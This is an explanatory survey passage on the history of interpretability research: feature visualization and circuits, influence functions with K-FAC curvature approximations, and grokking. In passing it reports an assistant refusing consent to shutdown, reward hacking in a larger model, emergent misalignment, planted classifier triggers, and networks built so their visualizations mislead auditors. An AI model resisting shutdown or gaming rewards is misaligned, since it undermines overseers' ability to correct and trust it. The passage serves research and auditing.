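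Another approach is to move the image slightly before each step. In each of 2,560 steps, Olah and his coauthors shifted it at random by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to five degrees and shifted it again. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions no longer raises the activation once the image has moved, so it tends not to build up.

Finally, researchers can train a second network on real images and search only among pictures it can generate. This gives the most realistic results, but it may be unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which come from the second network.

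In all these methods, a weak penalty leaves noise in the picture, while a strong one adds structure that the unit may not respond to. The structure added by the second network is an extreme case. The strictest constraint is to look only at real photographs, which show the causes of a high activation alongside things that merely accompany them, like the arm with the dumbbell. People adjust the penalties until the pictures look sensible, so a sensible-looking picture is weaker evidence about the network than it seems.

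### Units that respond to unrelated things

A single picture can also show too narrow a range of what a unit responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert studied a unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1, whose picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. They then generated several pictures at once, with an added reward for differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to the texture of fur. Real photographs broadly confirmed this. One that activated the unit showed a spoon with a color and texture similar to dog fur.

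The pictures generated for some units had nothing in common. Those for unit 4e:55 showed cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic because they have several meanings. "Feature Visualization" concluded that single units may not be the right pieces to divide a network into.

The alternative to studying single units is to study combinations of them. If a layer has two units, their activations can be plotted as a point on a plane, with one axis for each unit. A combination such as "both units equally active" is then a diagonal direction. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random directions seemed as meaningful as the axes, but later work by other researchers found that the axes were meaningful more often. Olah and his coauthors found that random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than single units. They admitted that they had almost no idea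 how to choose meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful ones existed.

### From pictures to circuits

The pictures also left out how the units work together. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Google Research's announcement of a follow-up article, said that the 2017 work had not shown how the units connect to what the network does in practice. At OpenAI, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues took up this question in *Zoom In* (2020) by studying circuits, small groups of features and the weights that connect them. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions in the activations, the circuits connecting them are understandable, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

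The team's best-supported example is a family of units in InceptionV1 that detect curves, each at a different angle. Feature visualization supplied one of seven arguments for this interpretation. It always produced images of curves, and because the search added only what raised a unit's activation, the curves must have been a cause of that activation. The team also tested the units on real photographs and artificial curves, and rotated images until one unit stopped responding and the next one started.

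The weights gave further evidence. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to a later one. Where the two detect curves at the same angle, the large positive weights in the grid are arranged in a curve. The weights from early detectors for the opposite angle are negative, so those detectors suppress the later one. The weights also allowed a test that a picture alone could not have supported. The team used this account to set a curve detector's weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the original.

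Another circuit processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads on separate paths through three layers. Each path suppresses the other, and the two then join in units that respond to both directions.

A third case offered an explanation for polysemantic units. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a unit that detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves units. A layer with n units has at most n perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still separate them.

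Superposition makes circuits much harder to read. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, their single weight represents 25 possible connections that can't be considered separately. The team called these polysemantic units a major challenge for its research and hoped that someone might "unfold" a network into units with one meaning each.

The team described its evidence that circuits recur across networks as anecdotal. It had found curve detectors in four kinds of image network but had not yet compared features and circuits systematically.

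The link between the pictures and the circuits is well documented. Google Research's 2017 announcement of the article, also titled *Feature Visualization*, said the article built on DeepDream. The 2020 essay described all its work on InceptionV1 as indebted to Mordvintsev's early explorations.

The change in motive is harder to date. *Zoom In* presented its purpose as scientific and compared the work to the invention of the microscope. A post of the same name, which recommended the essay to readers interested in AI alignment, described it as transparency research and noted Olah's belief that machine learning should seek understanding first, as the natural sciences do. Olah had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, so the absence of a stated safety aim does not prove that he had none. The aim is explicit in mechanistic interpretability, the field that followed. Barez and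 colleagues report that concern about AI safety motivates many of its studies, in the hope of detecting and controlling dangerous behavior.

### Testing whether the pictures help

For a decade, researchers had mostly judged feature visualizations by looking at them. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the pictures helped people predict what a network does. Participants saw reference images that strongly activated one feature map, the set of activations a single filter produces across an image. The references were either synthetic pictures made with the 2017 method or real photographs. Participants were then asked which of two new photographs would also activate the feature map strongly.

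| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures | 82% (± 4) |
| Real photographs | 92% (± 2) |
| Guessing | 50% |

These results come from the first experiment, which had ten participants. The synthetic pictures helped, since people who saw no references did little better than guessing. But people made more than twice as many mistakes with synthetic pictures as with photographs, and took about 3.7 seconds longer on the questions they got right. A second experiment with 23 participants replicated the findings. Experts did no better than lay people, and with a single reference image, accuracy was 65% for synthetic pictures and 73% for photographs. People did better with photographs even for feature maps that were hand-picked as easy to interpret.

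The test favored photographs in one respect, because the images people had to judge were also photographs. It also did not require people to know what caused an activation. Someone who had seen only dumbbells held by arms could predict a dumbbell unit's response to similar photographs without knowing whether it responded to the weight or the arm. Knowing the cause matters for unusual inputs, which are a large part of what safety researchers worry about. Still, Borowski and her coauthors had meant the photographs as a simple baseline, and the best-known method of feature visualization did not beat it.

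In 2023 Robert Geirhos, one of Borowski's coauthors, and other colleagues showed that feature visualizations can be entirely wrong by building networks whose visualizations were arbitrary images, unrelated to how the networks processed ordinary photographs. A developer could do the same to mislead an auditor who relied on the visualizations. The group also found that networks that had not been manipulated process synthetic pictures very differently from natural ones.

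Also in 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues set a task closer to a safety audit. They planted hidden triggers in an image classifier and tested whether tools that synthesize images helped people discover them. Because the researchers knew what they had planted, they could tell whether a person's interpretation was right, which is usually impossible with a real network. They also tested saliency methods, the descendants of Simonyan's maps, which often missed the triggers even in images that contained them.

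### The tool and the research program

By 2026, feature visualization belonged more to the field's history than to its everyday practice. Barez and colleagues credit the 2017 article and the circuits work with laying the foundation of modern mechanistic interpretability. But their survey mostly covers methods for language models, and no chapter or section is about feature visualization.

The change from images to text probably explains much of this. The search relies on tiny changes to the input, which words don't allow, and gradient attacks on language models face the same obstacle. Researchers can still collect the passages that activate a unit most, just as they can with photographs.

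Feature visualization raised questions that carried over to language models. If features are directions and networks pack many of them into few units, researchers need a way to find those directions, and sparse autoencoders are one attempt. Researchers also began to study circuits in language models. The most ambitious goal of circuit research, a complete account of how a network works, is now in dispute. The DeepMind team has given it up, while Barez and colleagues still count it among six current orientations in the field.

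The main benefit of feature visualization was therefore the research program it led to. The method works on image networks and gives people some information about them, but ordinary photographs often give more. Using it in regular safety work would require better evidence than the 2020 and 2023 tests provided.

The credit for the program also needs qualification. Barez and colleagues trace the idea that a network can spread a concept over several units to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work. They also describe how, in 2015, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues inspected individual units in networks that process text and found some that tracked quotation marks and line lengths. Others might have discovered polysemantic units and circuits without DeepDream, though perhaps later and with less public enthusiasm.

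This history supports patience with such research. Zeiler and Fergus reported a lower error rate in their first paper, but the work that led to circuits took eleven years, from the Montreal report to *Zoom In*. Researchers had no objective score for most of that progress, and one who gave up when the pictures failed at 20 × 20 pixels would have had a good reason.

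## Influence functions and curvature approximations

Training-data attribution is the attempt to trace a model's behavior back to particular training examples. One of its main tools is the influence function, which estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Statisticians worked out the formula decades ago to deal with unreliable data. The approximations that make it practical for large networks come from optimization research aimed at training networks faster.

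### Bad data points and the influence formula

In 1974 the statistician Frank Hampel asked how far one bad data point can move an estimate, a question in robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few wrong values can't spoil. Changing 10 to 100 in the list 1, 2, 3, 10 raises the mean from 4 to 26.5 but leaves the median at 2.5. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed the idea into regression diagnostics that showed which observations a fitted line depended on most. The datasets were tiny. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) cites a 1980 paper with 24 observations and 10 parameters, few enough to calculate everything exactly.

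The formula takes a few steps to derive. Suppose the parameters θ minimize the average loss over n training examples.

1. At the minimum, the average slope of the loss is zero.
2. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε. At the old parameters the slope is ε∇L(z), so they no longer minimize the loss.
3. The parameters have to move by some small amount Δ until the slope is zero again. The Hessian H is a table showing how the slope for each parameter changes as each of the others moves, so a move of Δ changes the slope by HΔ.
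4. Solving ε∇L(z) + HΔ = 0 gives Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
5. The loss on a test example changes by its own slope times this move. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on the test example:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The influence is minus the test gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. Removing an example changes its weight by −1/n.

The mean is a simple case because it is the value of θ that minimizes the average of ½(x − θ)². The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. At θ = 4, the loss for the data point 10 has a slope of 4 − 10 = −6 and a curvature of 1, so the influence of this point on the mean is 6. Removing it means setting ε to −1/4, so the formula predicts that the mean will fall by 1.5. It actually falls by 2, to the mean of 1, 2 and 3. The formula is exact only for a tiny change in weight, and dropping one of four points is a large change that also removes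 a quarter of the curvature. Dividing 1.5 by the remaining 3/4 gives the correct answer. With 1,000 data points, the prediction would be only 0.1% too small.

The Hessian matters more when there are many parameters. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and a training example pushes equally hard in both. The parameters then move 100 times as far in the flat direction, because a move in the steep one would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. Koh and Liang tested the effect of leaving the Hessian out, using a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 then appeared to help the model recognize a test image of a 7, though many turned out to hurt when the Hessian was included.

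### Explaining predictions

Koh and Liang at Stanford brought influence functions into deep learning. They wanted to find out why a system made a particular prediction, so that developers could improve their models, scientists could learn from them and the people affected could get an explanation. They also discussed attacks on training data as a security risk. Their paper still counts as research without a safety motivation because its main purpose was explanation.

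Koh and Liang needed to multiply the inverse Hessian by the gradient for a test example. A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, and inverting it takes roughly p³ operations, so they never wrote the matrix out. They used methods from optimization research to approximate the product by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by vectors. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as one gradient. Once they had the result for a test example, they could reuse it for every training example.

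Koh and Liang (2017) checked their influence-function estimates by removing training images and retraining. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They also tested a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training, which violates the assumptions of the derivation, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86.

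In one demonstration, they deleted 20 of the 24 young children from a dataset of diabetic patients, so that three of the four remaining children had returned to hospital. A model trained on this data to predict which patients would return misclassified many children in the test set. Influence scores traced the errors to the four children, each of whom was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The cause was not clear from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

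Influence functions can also be used to attack a model. Koh and Liang used them to work out how to alter the training images of a network that correctly classified 591 of 600 pictures of dogs and fish. They attacked each of the 591 pictures separately. Altering one of the 1,800 training images, too slightly for anyone to see, flipped the network's answer on 57% of the pictures, and altering ten flipped all but one. The attack was a training-data version of adversarial examples, although they retrained only the network's top layer.

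### Fragile estimates and the question they answer

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, pointed out that the 0.86 result came from a very small network, one of the few deep networks on which the method had been shown to work, and tested others. In a tiny network whose Hessian they could calculate exactly, the method's estimates had a rank correlation with retraining of 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.95 in a small convolutional network and 0.24 in a 50-layer network.

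The results were mixed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, most of the networks had correlations above 0.6 for their hardest test image. But on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations for both test images were below 0.15.

Basu and colleagues also had reason to doubt their own standard of comparison. When they trained the ImageNet model for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large could hide the effect of a single image. They suggested measuring the effect of groups of images instead.

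Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accepted that the estimates match retraining poorly, but argued that retraining was the wrong comparison. They split the mismatch into five parts:

- A network retrained from scratch can settle at a different minimum that is just as good.
- To make sure that the Hessian has an inverse, researchers add a constant to it, called damping, which keeps the parameters close to where they started.
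- Developers usually stop training early, so retraining partly shows the effect of training for longer.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- The solver finds the inverse only approximately.

The first three of these accounted for most of the mismatch on every task. They reflect differences in what is being measured, whereas the linear approximation and the solver introduce real errors. In most networks, these errors were at least ten times smaller.

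Bae and colleagues then wrote down the question that the formula does answer. They called it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It gives the parameters θ that minimize

(1/N) Σ D(new output, old output) − εL(z) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_old‖².

The sum runs over the N training examples, and D measures how far the model's output on each example has moved. For squared error, D is the squared difference between the new and old outputs. The middle term rewards a higher loss on the removed example z, and the last term penalizes any movement of the parameters. The PBRF therefore describes a model that unlearns z while otherwise changing as little as possible.

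The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with the measured change in test loss when the group removed single images from a set of handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
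| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The group designed the PBRF to match what the formula computes, so high correlations in the last column are less surprising than they look. But they do show that the remaining approximations are good. Other researchers have adopted this new standard. For example, *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the joint influence of many examples, checks its estimates against the PBRF.

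This reply helps someone looking for mislabeled examples, who needs only a good ranking, which Bae and his coauthors showed the PBRF provides. But a developer who wants to know whether a model would have learned to deceive users without certain documents needs to predict the result of retraining, and Basu's results still apply there. Bae's group also found that the straight-line error rises sharply as more examples are removed at once, as happens when a developer filters a dataset.

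### Curvature for faster training

In 2015 James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC) to speed up training. Ordinary gradient descent uses the same step size in every direction. An optimizer that uses curvature can take longer steps in directions where the loss curves gently and shorter ones where it curves sharply, but it needs an inverse curvature matrix, which influence functions also require.

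Consider a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. It has 10⁶ weights, so its curvature matrix has 10¹² entries. At four bytes each, they fill four terabytes, and inverting the matrix takes about 10¹⁸ operations. K-FAC avoids this in the following way:

1. It ignores curvature between different layers and gives each layer its own matrix.
2. The slope for any one weight is the activation coming into it times the slope at the output it feeds. Each entry of the layer's matrix is therefore an average, over many examples, of a product of two activations and two output slopes.
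3. K-FAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages. One table holds the averages for every pair of inputs, and another holds those for every pair of outputs.
4. Because of the way the two tables combine, called a Kronecker product, inverting each one separately gives the inverse of the whole.

Each table has a million entries, so the layer needs two million numbers instead of a trillion, and inverting both tables takes about two billion operations.

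The third step introduces an error. Suppose that, for one weight, the squared activation is 1 in the first example and 3 in the second, while the squared output slope is 3 in the first and 1 in the second. The product is 3 both times, so the true average is 3. K-FAC averages each factor separately, getting 2 and 2, then multiplies them to get 4. In 2018 Thomas George and colleagues published a correction, EK-FAC, which keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each of them directly. In this case it gives 3. For the layer described above, EK-FAC needs a third table of a million numbers.

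K-FAC is in one respect better suited to influence functions than to its original use in training. Parameters keep changing during training, so an optimizer has to keep updating the inverse. Influence functions apply to a finished model, so researchers invert the tables once and reuse the result for every query.

### Language models of up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse contributed to both lines of research, co-writing the K-FAC paper and the 2022 reply to Basu. He then worked with researchers at Anthropic on *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023). That paper was motivated by safety, and it appeared 49 years after Hampel's paper and eight after K-FAC. Its abstract begins with the aim of understanding models to reduce their risks. One question in the introduction is whether a model that begs its user not to shut it down is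 repeating passages from its training data or building on a detailed model of the world.

The group studied four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Until then, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to had 300 million. Language models apply the same layer to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, so each gradient is a sum over tokens. The original K-FAC did not allow for this. The group fitted the two tables as though the tokens were independent, then used the exact summed gradients in the EK-FAC correction. The group covered only the parameters in the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately, and left out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens.

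The second obstacle was that the formula also needs a gradient for every candidate training passage. Scanning the whole training set for a single query would have cost as much as training the model, or millions of dollars. The group tried a keyword search that kept the 10,000 passages sharing the most distinctive words with the query, but this missed influential passages that shared its ideas but few of its words. The group also compressed the gradients of many queries so that they fit in memory together, then computed each passage's gradient once and compared it with all of them. For most experiments it scanned at least 10 million passages, still a fraction of the training data.

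Grosse and colleagues tested the influence estimates against the PBRF on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model, but not on the larger models. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as the older iterative method did, and was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Both methods agreed with it better than the dot product of the two gradients, which ignores curvature.

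The most consistent finding was that in larger models, the most influential training passages were closer in meaning to the model's answer. One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In the smallest model, the most influential passages shared short phrases with the answer but had almost nothing to do with its meaning. One, about a political crisis in Israel, contained the words "continue existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal seems lonely and pleads with its crew to stay. Another described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

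The group concluded that the models role-play mainly by imitating similar behavior in their training data, without sophisticated planning. This interpretation is reassuring for someone worried about AI systems that resist shutdown, but the evidence for it is limited. The assistant that gave these answers was a larger model, further trained (fine-tuned) on human preferences. The group analyzed smaller models without that training, and said it was unsure how far its conclusions applied to the larger one.

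No single passage explained an answer. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Famous quotations were the exception, because the top passages always contained the quotation itself. The group found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence in its ordinary answers.

Influence scores also revealed a weakness that nobody had been looking for. The group invented the fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, then measured how much different sentences influenced a model's ability to complete it. Sentences that gave the office before the name had high influence. When the name came first, influence fell sharply, and deleting the office from the sentence made no further difference. The models had apparently learned nothing about the relation from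 the reversed sentence.

The group acknowledged that it had not tested whether the PBRF captures the changes in training that safety researchers care about, and it expected influence functions to miss large reorganizations inside a network. These gaps are serious because a dangerous ability might appear through such a reorganization.

### Tracing unwanted behavior to training data

Later work has addressed some of these limits. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extended the method to models that are pre-trained and then fine-tuned, such as chatbots. In its tests on a model with about 1.6 million parameters, EK-FAC scored 0.612 for accuracy when it covered both the attention layers and the multilayer perceptrons, and 0.523 when it covered only the perceptrons. The 2023 shortcut of covering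 only the perceptrons therefore saves computation but reduces accuracy somewhat. Another approximation gave poor estimates and needed about 120 times as much computation for each pair of examples.

The most direct safety application is to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as bad advice, behaves badly in general. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores to choose which training examples to keep, then retrained the models. Keeping high-scoring examples increased misalignment, and keeping low-scoring ones reduced it. This retraining test is stronger evidence than agreement with the PBRF, because it measures the behavior a developer wants to change.

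The paper also tested filtering with a rubric that graded each example on qualities such as how wrong and how assertive it was. The grades correlated somewhat with the influence scores, but filtering by grade worked less well than filtering by influence score. Nobody could explain what made the examples influential, and the most influential ones differed from model to model. A developer could use the influence scores to clean one dataset for one model, but would not learn a rule to apply to the next.

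*Concept Influence* (2026) combined influence functions with interpretability to try to make the scores more meaningful. It found that a small share of the training data drove much of the undesirable behavior, and that removing this data changed the behavior predictably. Standard influence functions could also find such data, but they gave high scores to examples with syntax similar to the query's. The concept-based version, which measures influence on a concept represented inside the model, found examples closer in meaning. Both methods worked best when the tested behavior was very different from the training data, as in emergent misalignment.

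Researchers have also applied the mathematics to steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behavior. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses curvature to weight the examples it builds the direction from. This weighting favors examples that affect the intended concept over those that disturb the model broadly.

Several competing methods avoid the inverse Hessian. Barez and colleagues describe TracIn, which compares training and test gradients at checkpoints saved during training and sums the results. Datamodels require training many models on random subsets of the data and fitting a linear rule to the outcomes. TRAK gets similar quality with much less computation by treating the network as approximately linear and reducing the dimension of its gradients. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares activations instead of gradients, arguing that influence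 functions take a lot of computation and assume a simpler loss than neural networks have. It can also search for harmful behaviors that nobody has specified in advance, whereas an influence function needs a query.

Many attribution methods are available, and the choice among them can affect the answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a model's data. For example, a company might do this to dispute that a particular dataset caused some harm. The paper recommends against relying on a single method.

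Influence functions are now a working method. The retraining experiments of 2026 show that they can find data that makes a model misbehave, and in at least one comparison they did so better than a simpler filter. To be used regularly for safety, they would need to be practical on the largest models, and Barez and colleagues still list computation, memory and variation between training runs among the unsolved problems.

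## Grokking

Grokking, which researchers discovered by mistake, is generalization that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. The network first answers every training example correctly while failing on new ones, and only much later starts to get the new ones right too.

### The run nobody stopped

A small group at OpenAI was training a network to do arithmetic. Engineers usually stop a run once the loss on unseen examples starts to rise, because by then the network is mostly memorizing. But a member of the group went on vacation and forgot to stop a run, and the others noticed from automatic tests that the network had become accurate on problems it had never seen. The group's leader, Alethea Power, described the discovery as lucky at a conference in September 2022, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*

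In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) said they studied the effect to understand why overparametrized networks, which have more than enough parameters to memorize their training data, can still do well on new data. Small tables of arithmetic seemed suitable because anyone could repeat the experiments on a single graphics processor. They gave no safety reason, so the work was undirected in the sense used here.

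The main example was division modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 3 + 4 equals 2 modulo 5. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The full table for 97 has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, on half of them and kept the rest for testing. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn that 12 follows 11 only from the equations. It had about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols, or roughly 86 for every training equation.

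Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The loss on those unseen equations rose for most of the first 100,000 steps. Anyone following the usual practice would have stopped the run and concluded that the network could only memorize.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On another task, combining reorderings of five objects, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point lengthened the typical wait by 40–50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose more or less together. On one complicated formula, the network did not generalize within the allotted time, even when trained on 95% of the table.

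It also depended on weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step so that only those the gradient keeps reinforcing stay large. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most of the other training changes the group tried. The group used it in most experiments but left it out of the famous million-step run to emphasize how late generalization can begin, so the best-known picture of grokking shows an extreme case.

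### How a network adds on a circle

Power's group had noticed that a network trained on modular addition arranged the numbers in a circle, but had not worked out what the network did with them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked this out for a smaller network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, led the work and credited Chris Olah and others at Anthropic with mentoring him. The group used the circuits approach that Olah's team had developed on image classifiers.

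It trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The group found that the trained network works as follows, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number called a frequency:

1. It turns the input a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same for b.
2. It combines the two points using the identities of school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the point for a + b.
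3. It scores every candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).
4. It repeats this for several frequencies and adds up the scores. The highest total is the answer.

The method works because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which here happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of p. For example, if a = 3, b = 4 and p = 5, the correct answer is 2, since 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2.

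| Candidate c | a + b − c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to identify the right answer here, but adding the second widens its lead from 0.69 to 2.5. With a modulus of 113, the extra frequencies matter much more. On any single frequency, two wrong answers score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The wrong answers that score high differ between frequencies, so the errors cancel when the network adds the scores. Nanda's main network used five of the 56 possible frequencies.

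The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Five cosine waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output sharply raised the loss. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the remainder had been slightly harmful noise. Blocking the ten internal directions that carry the five frequencies made the network do worse than random guessing.

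### Three phases and the reason for measuring them

Once Nanda and his coauthors knew the algorithm, they could look for traces of it in earlier versions of the same network. They built two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly inside a network before its behavior changes. Restricted loss measures how well the network performs when only the five frequencies are kept in its output. Excluded loss measures its performance on the training data when those five are removed. Memorized answers mostly survive the removal because they are spread thinly over all frequencies, but calculated answers do not, so excluded loss rises as the network shifts from recalling answers to calculating them.

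Training fell into three phases, counted in epochs, or passes through the training data:

- **Memorization, up to epoch 1,400.** The network learned the training pairs by heart. It made no use of the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400.** Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was building the circle method while its visible performance hardly changed.
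- **Cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000.** The network shed its memorized answers, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

The sudden improvement therefore came after the network had learned the general method. Nanda's group attributed this sequence to weight decay, which pushes the network toward smaller weights. At the same training loss, the general method needs smaller weights than about 3,800 separately memorized answers, so weight decay favors it. Barez and colleagues report a later test of this kind of explanation, in which Varma and colleagues treated grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. They predicted that some networks would "ungrok", meaning lose the ability to generalize after gaining it, and then confirmed this.

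But weight decay cannot fully explain grokking. Nanda's networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularization, meaning pressure towards simpler solutions, yet Power's headline run had no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suspected that optimizer instabilities, which other researchers had seen in such runs, acted as a hidden form of regularization. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) studied a model simple enough to analyze mathematically and found delayed generalization without weight decay. The delay depended on several factors together, including the starting parameters and the amount of data relative to the size of the problem. The three phases may describe networks trained with weight decay better than grokking in general.

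Nanda's paper brought a safety motive to grokking research. Larger models sometimes gain abilities abruptly, and the paper cited a 2022 experiment in which making a model only 30% larger led to reward hacking that smaller models had not shown. If a dangerous behavior can appear suddenly, tests of behavior may give no warning. A measure that changed earlier and was causally linked to the new behavior might provide a warning.

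Nanda and his coauthors acknowledged that they were far from this. Their analysis took a lot of manual work, their measures apply to small networks on one task, and they could not predict when the change would come. Networks trained from different random starting points also settle on different frequencies. The group identified the right five by studying the finished network, so it could not have calculated its measures during the original run.

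### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Researchers soon asked whether every network that learns modular addition does it this way. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalized the method to any finite group. A group is a set of operations, such as rotations or reorderings, that combine according to certain rules. Each operation can be represented as a matrix, or grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two operations. Nanda's sines and cosines are the entries of rotation matrices.

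The three researchers trained networks to combine the 120 possible reorderings of five objects and found that the networks used the matrix method. But a group has several such representations, and networks with different random starting points learned different ones, in different orders. The researchers called this weak universality, meaning that the networks learn the same kind of solution but its details are arbitrary. They concluded that interpreting one network is not enough to understand others trained on the same task.

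Researchers disputed even the shared method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Stander and colleagues found a different kind of circuit in networks trained in the same way on reorderings. For modular addition, Nanda's "clock" adds two angles, but a team at MIT found networks that average the two points on the circle instead. In this "pizza" method, the average falls on the line halfway between the two points, like a cut through a pizza. Some networks used both methods at once. According to Quanta Magazine, varieties of the clock and the pizza made up about 40% of the algorithms the MIT team found, and the team could not decipher the rest.

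McCracken and colleagues offered a way to reconcile these findings using the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. Each remainder narrows the answer to a small set, and only one number is in both sets. The exact theorem needs a modulus that can be factored, and 113 is prime, so they argued that networks use an approximate version. Each neuron responds to a set of answers that are close together when one steps around the circle by a fixed stride, and the right answer is the one where enough of these sets overlap.

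The group tested this on networks with one to four layers and on both the clock and pizza designs. It predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs would grow only logarithmically with the modulus, and its measurements fitted this well. The theory assumes that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency, and the experiments supported that assumption.

Whether this means networks learn one algorithm or several depends on the level of description, since the clock and pizza algorithms reach the same answer through different arithmetic. Researchers took three years to get this far, even though the networks were tiny and they already knew the task's correct answers.

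### Does grokking happen in real models?

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) found little evidence that much-studied puzzles such as grokking, double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis matter in practice. Grokking occurs mostly on small, artificial datasets and weakens as the data grows. Researchers have produced it on other kinds of data by starting training with parameters far larger than anyone would normally use. Grokking also looks more dramatic when researchers plot accuracy, which can jump while the loss changes less sharply.

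*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained networks of many sizes on modular arithmetic and found that the range of sizes that consistently grok narrows as the modulus grows. With moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no size it tried showed delayed generalization in every one of its ten runs. If grokking is already fragile at a modulus of 199, one shouldn't expect it in the same form in a model trained on much of the internet.

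Jeffares and van der Schaar also mocked the habit of explaining each puzzle separately. They showed that the count of parameters that round to a prime number tracks test performance in both grokking and double descent. The pattern is real in their examples but is no use for understanding other networks.

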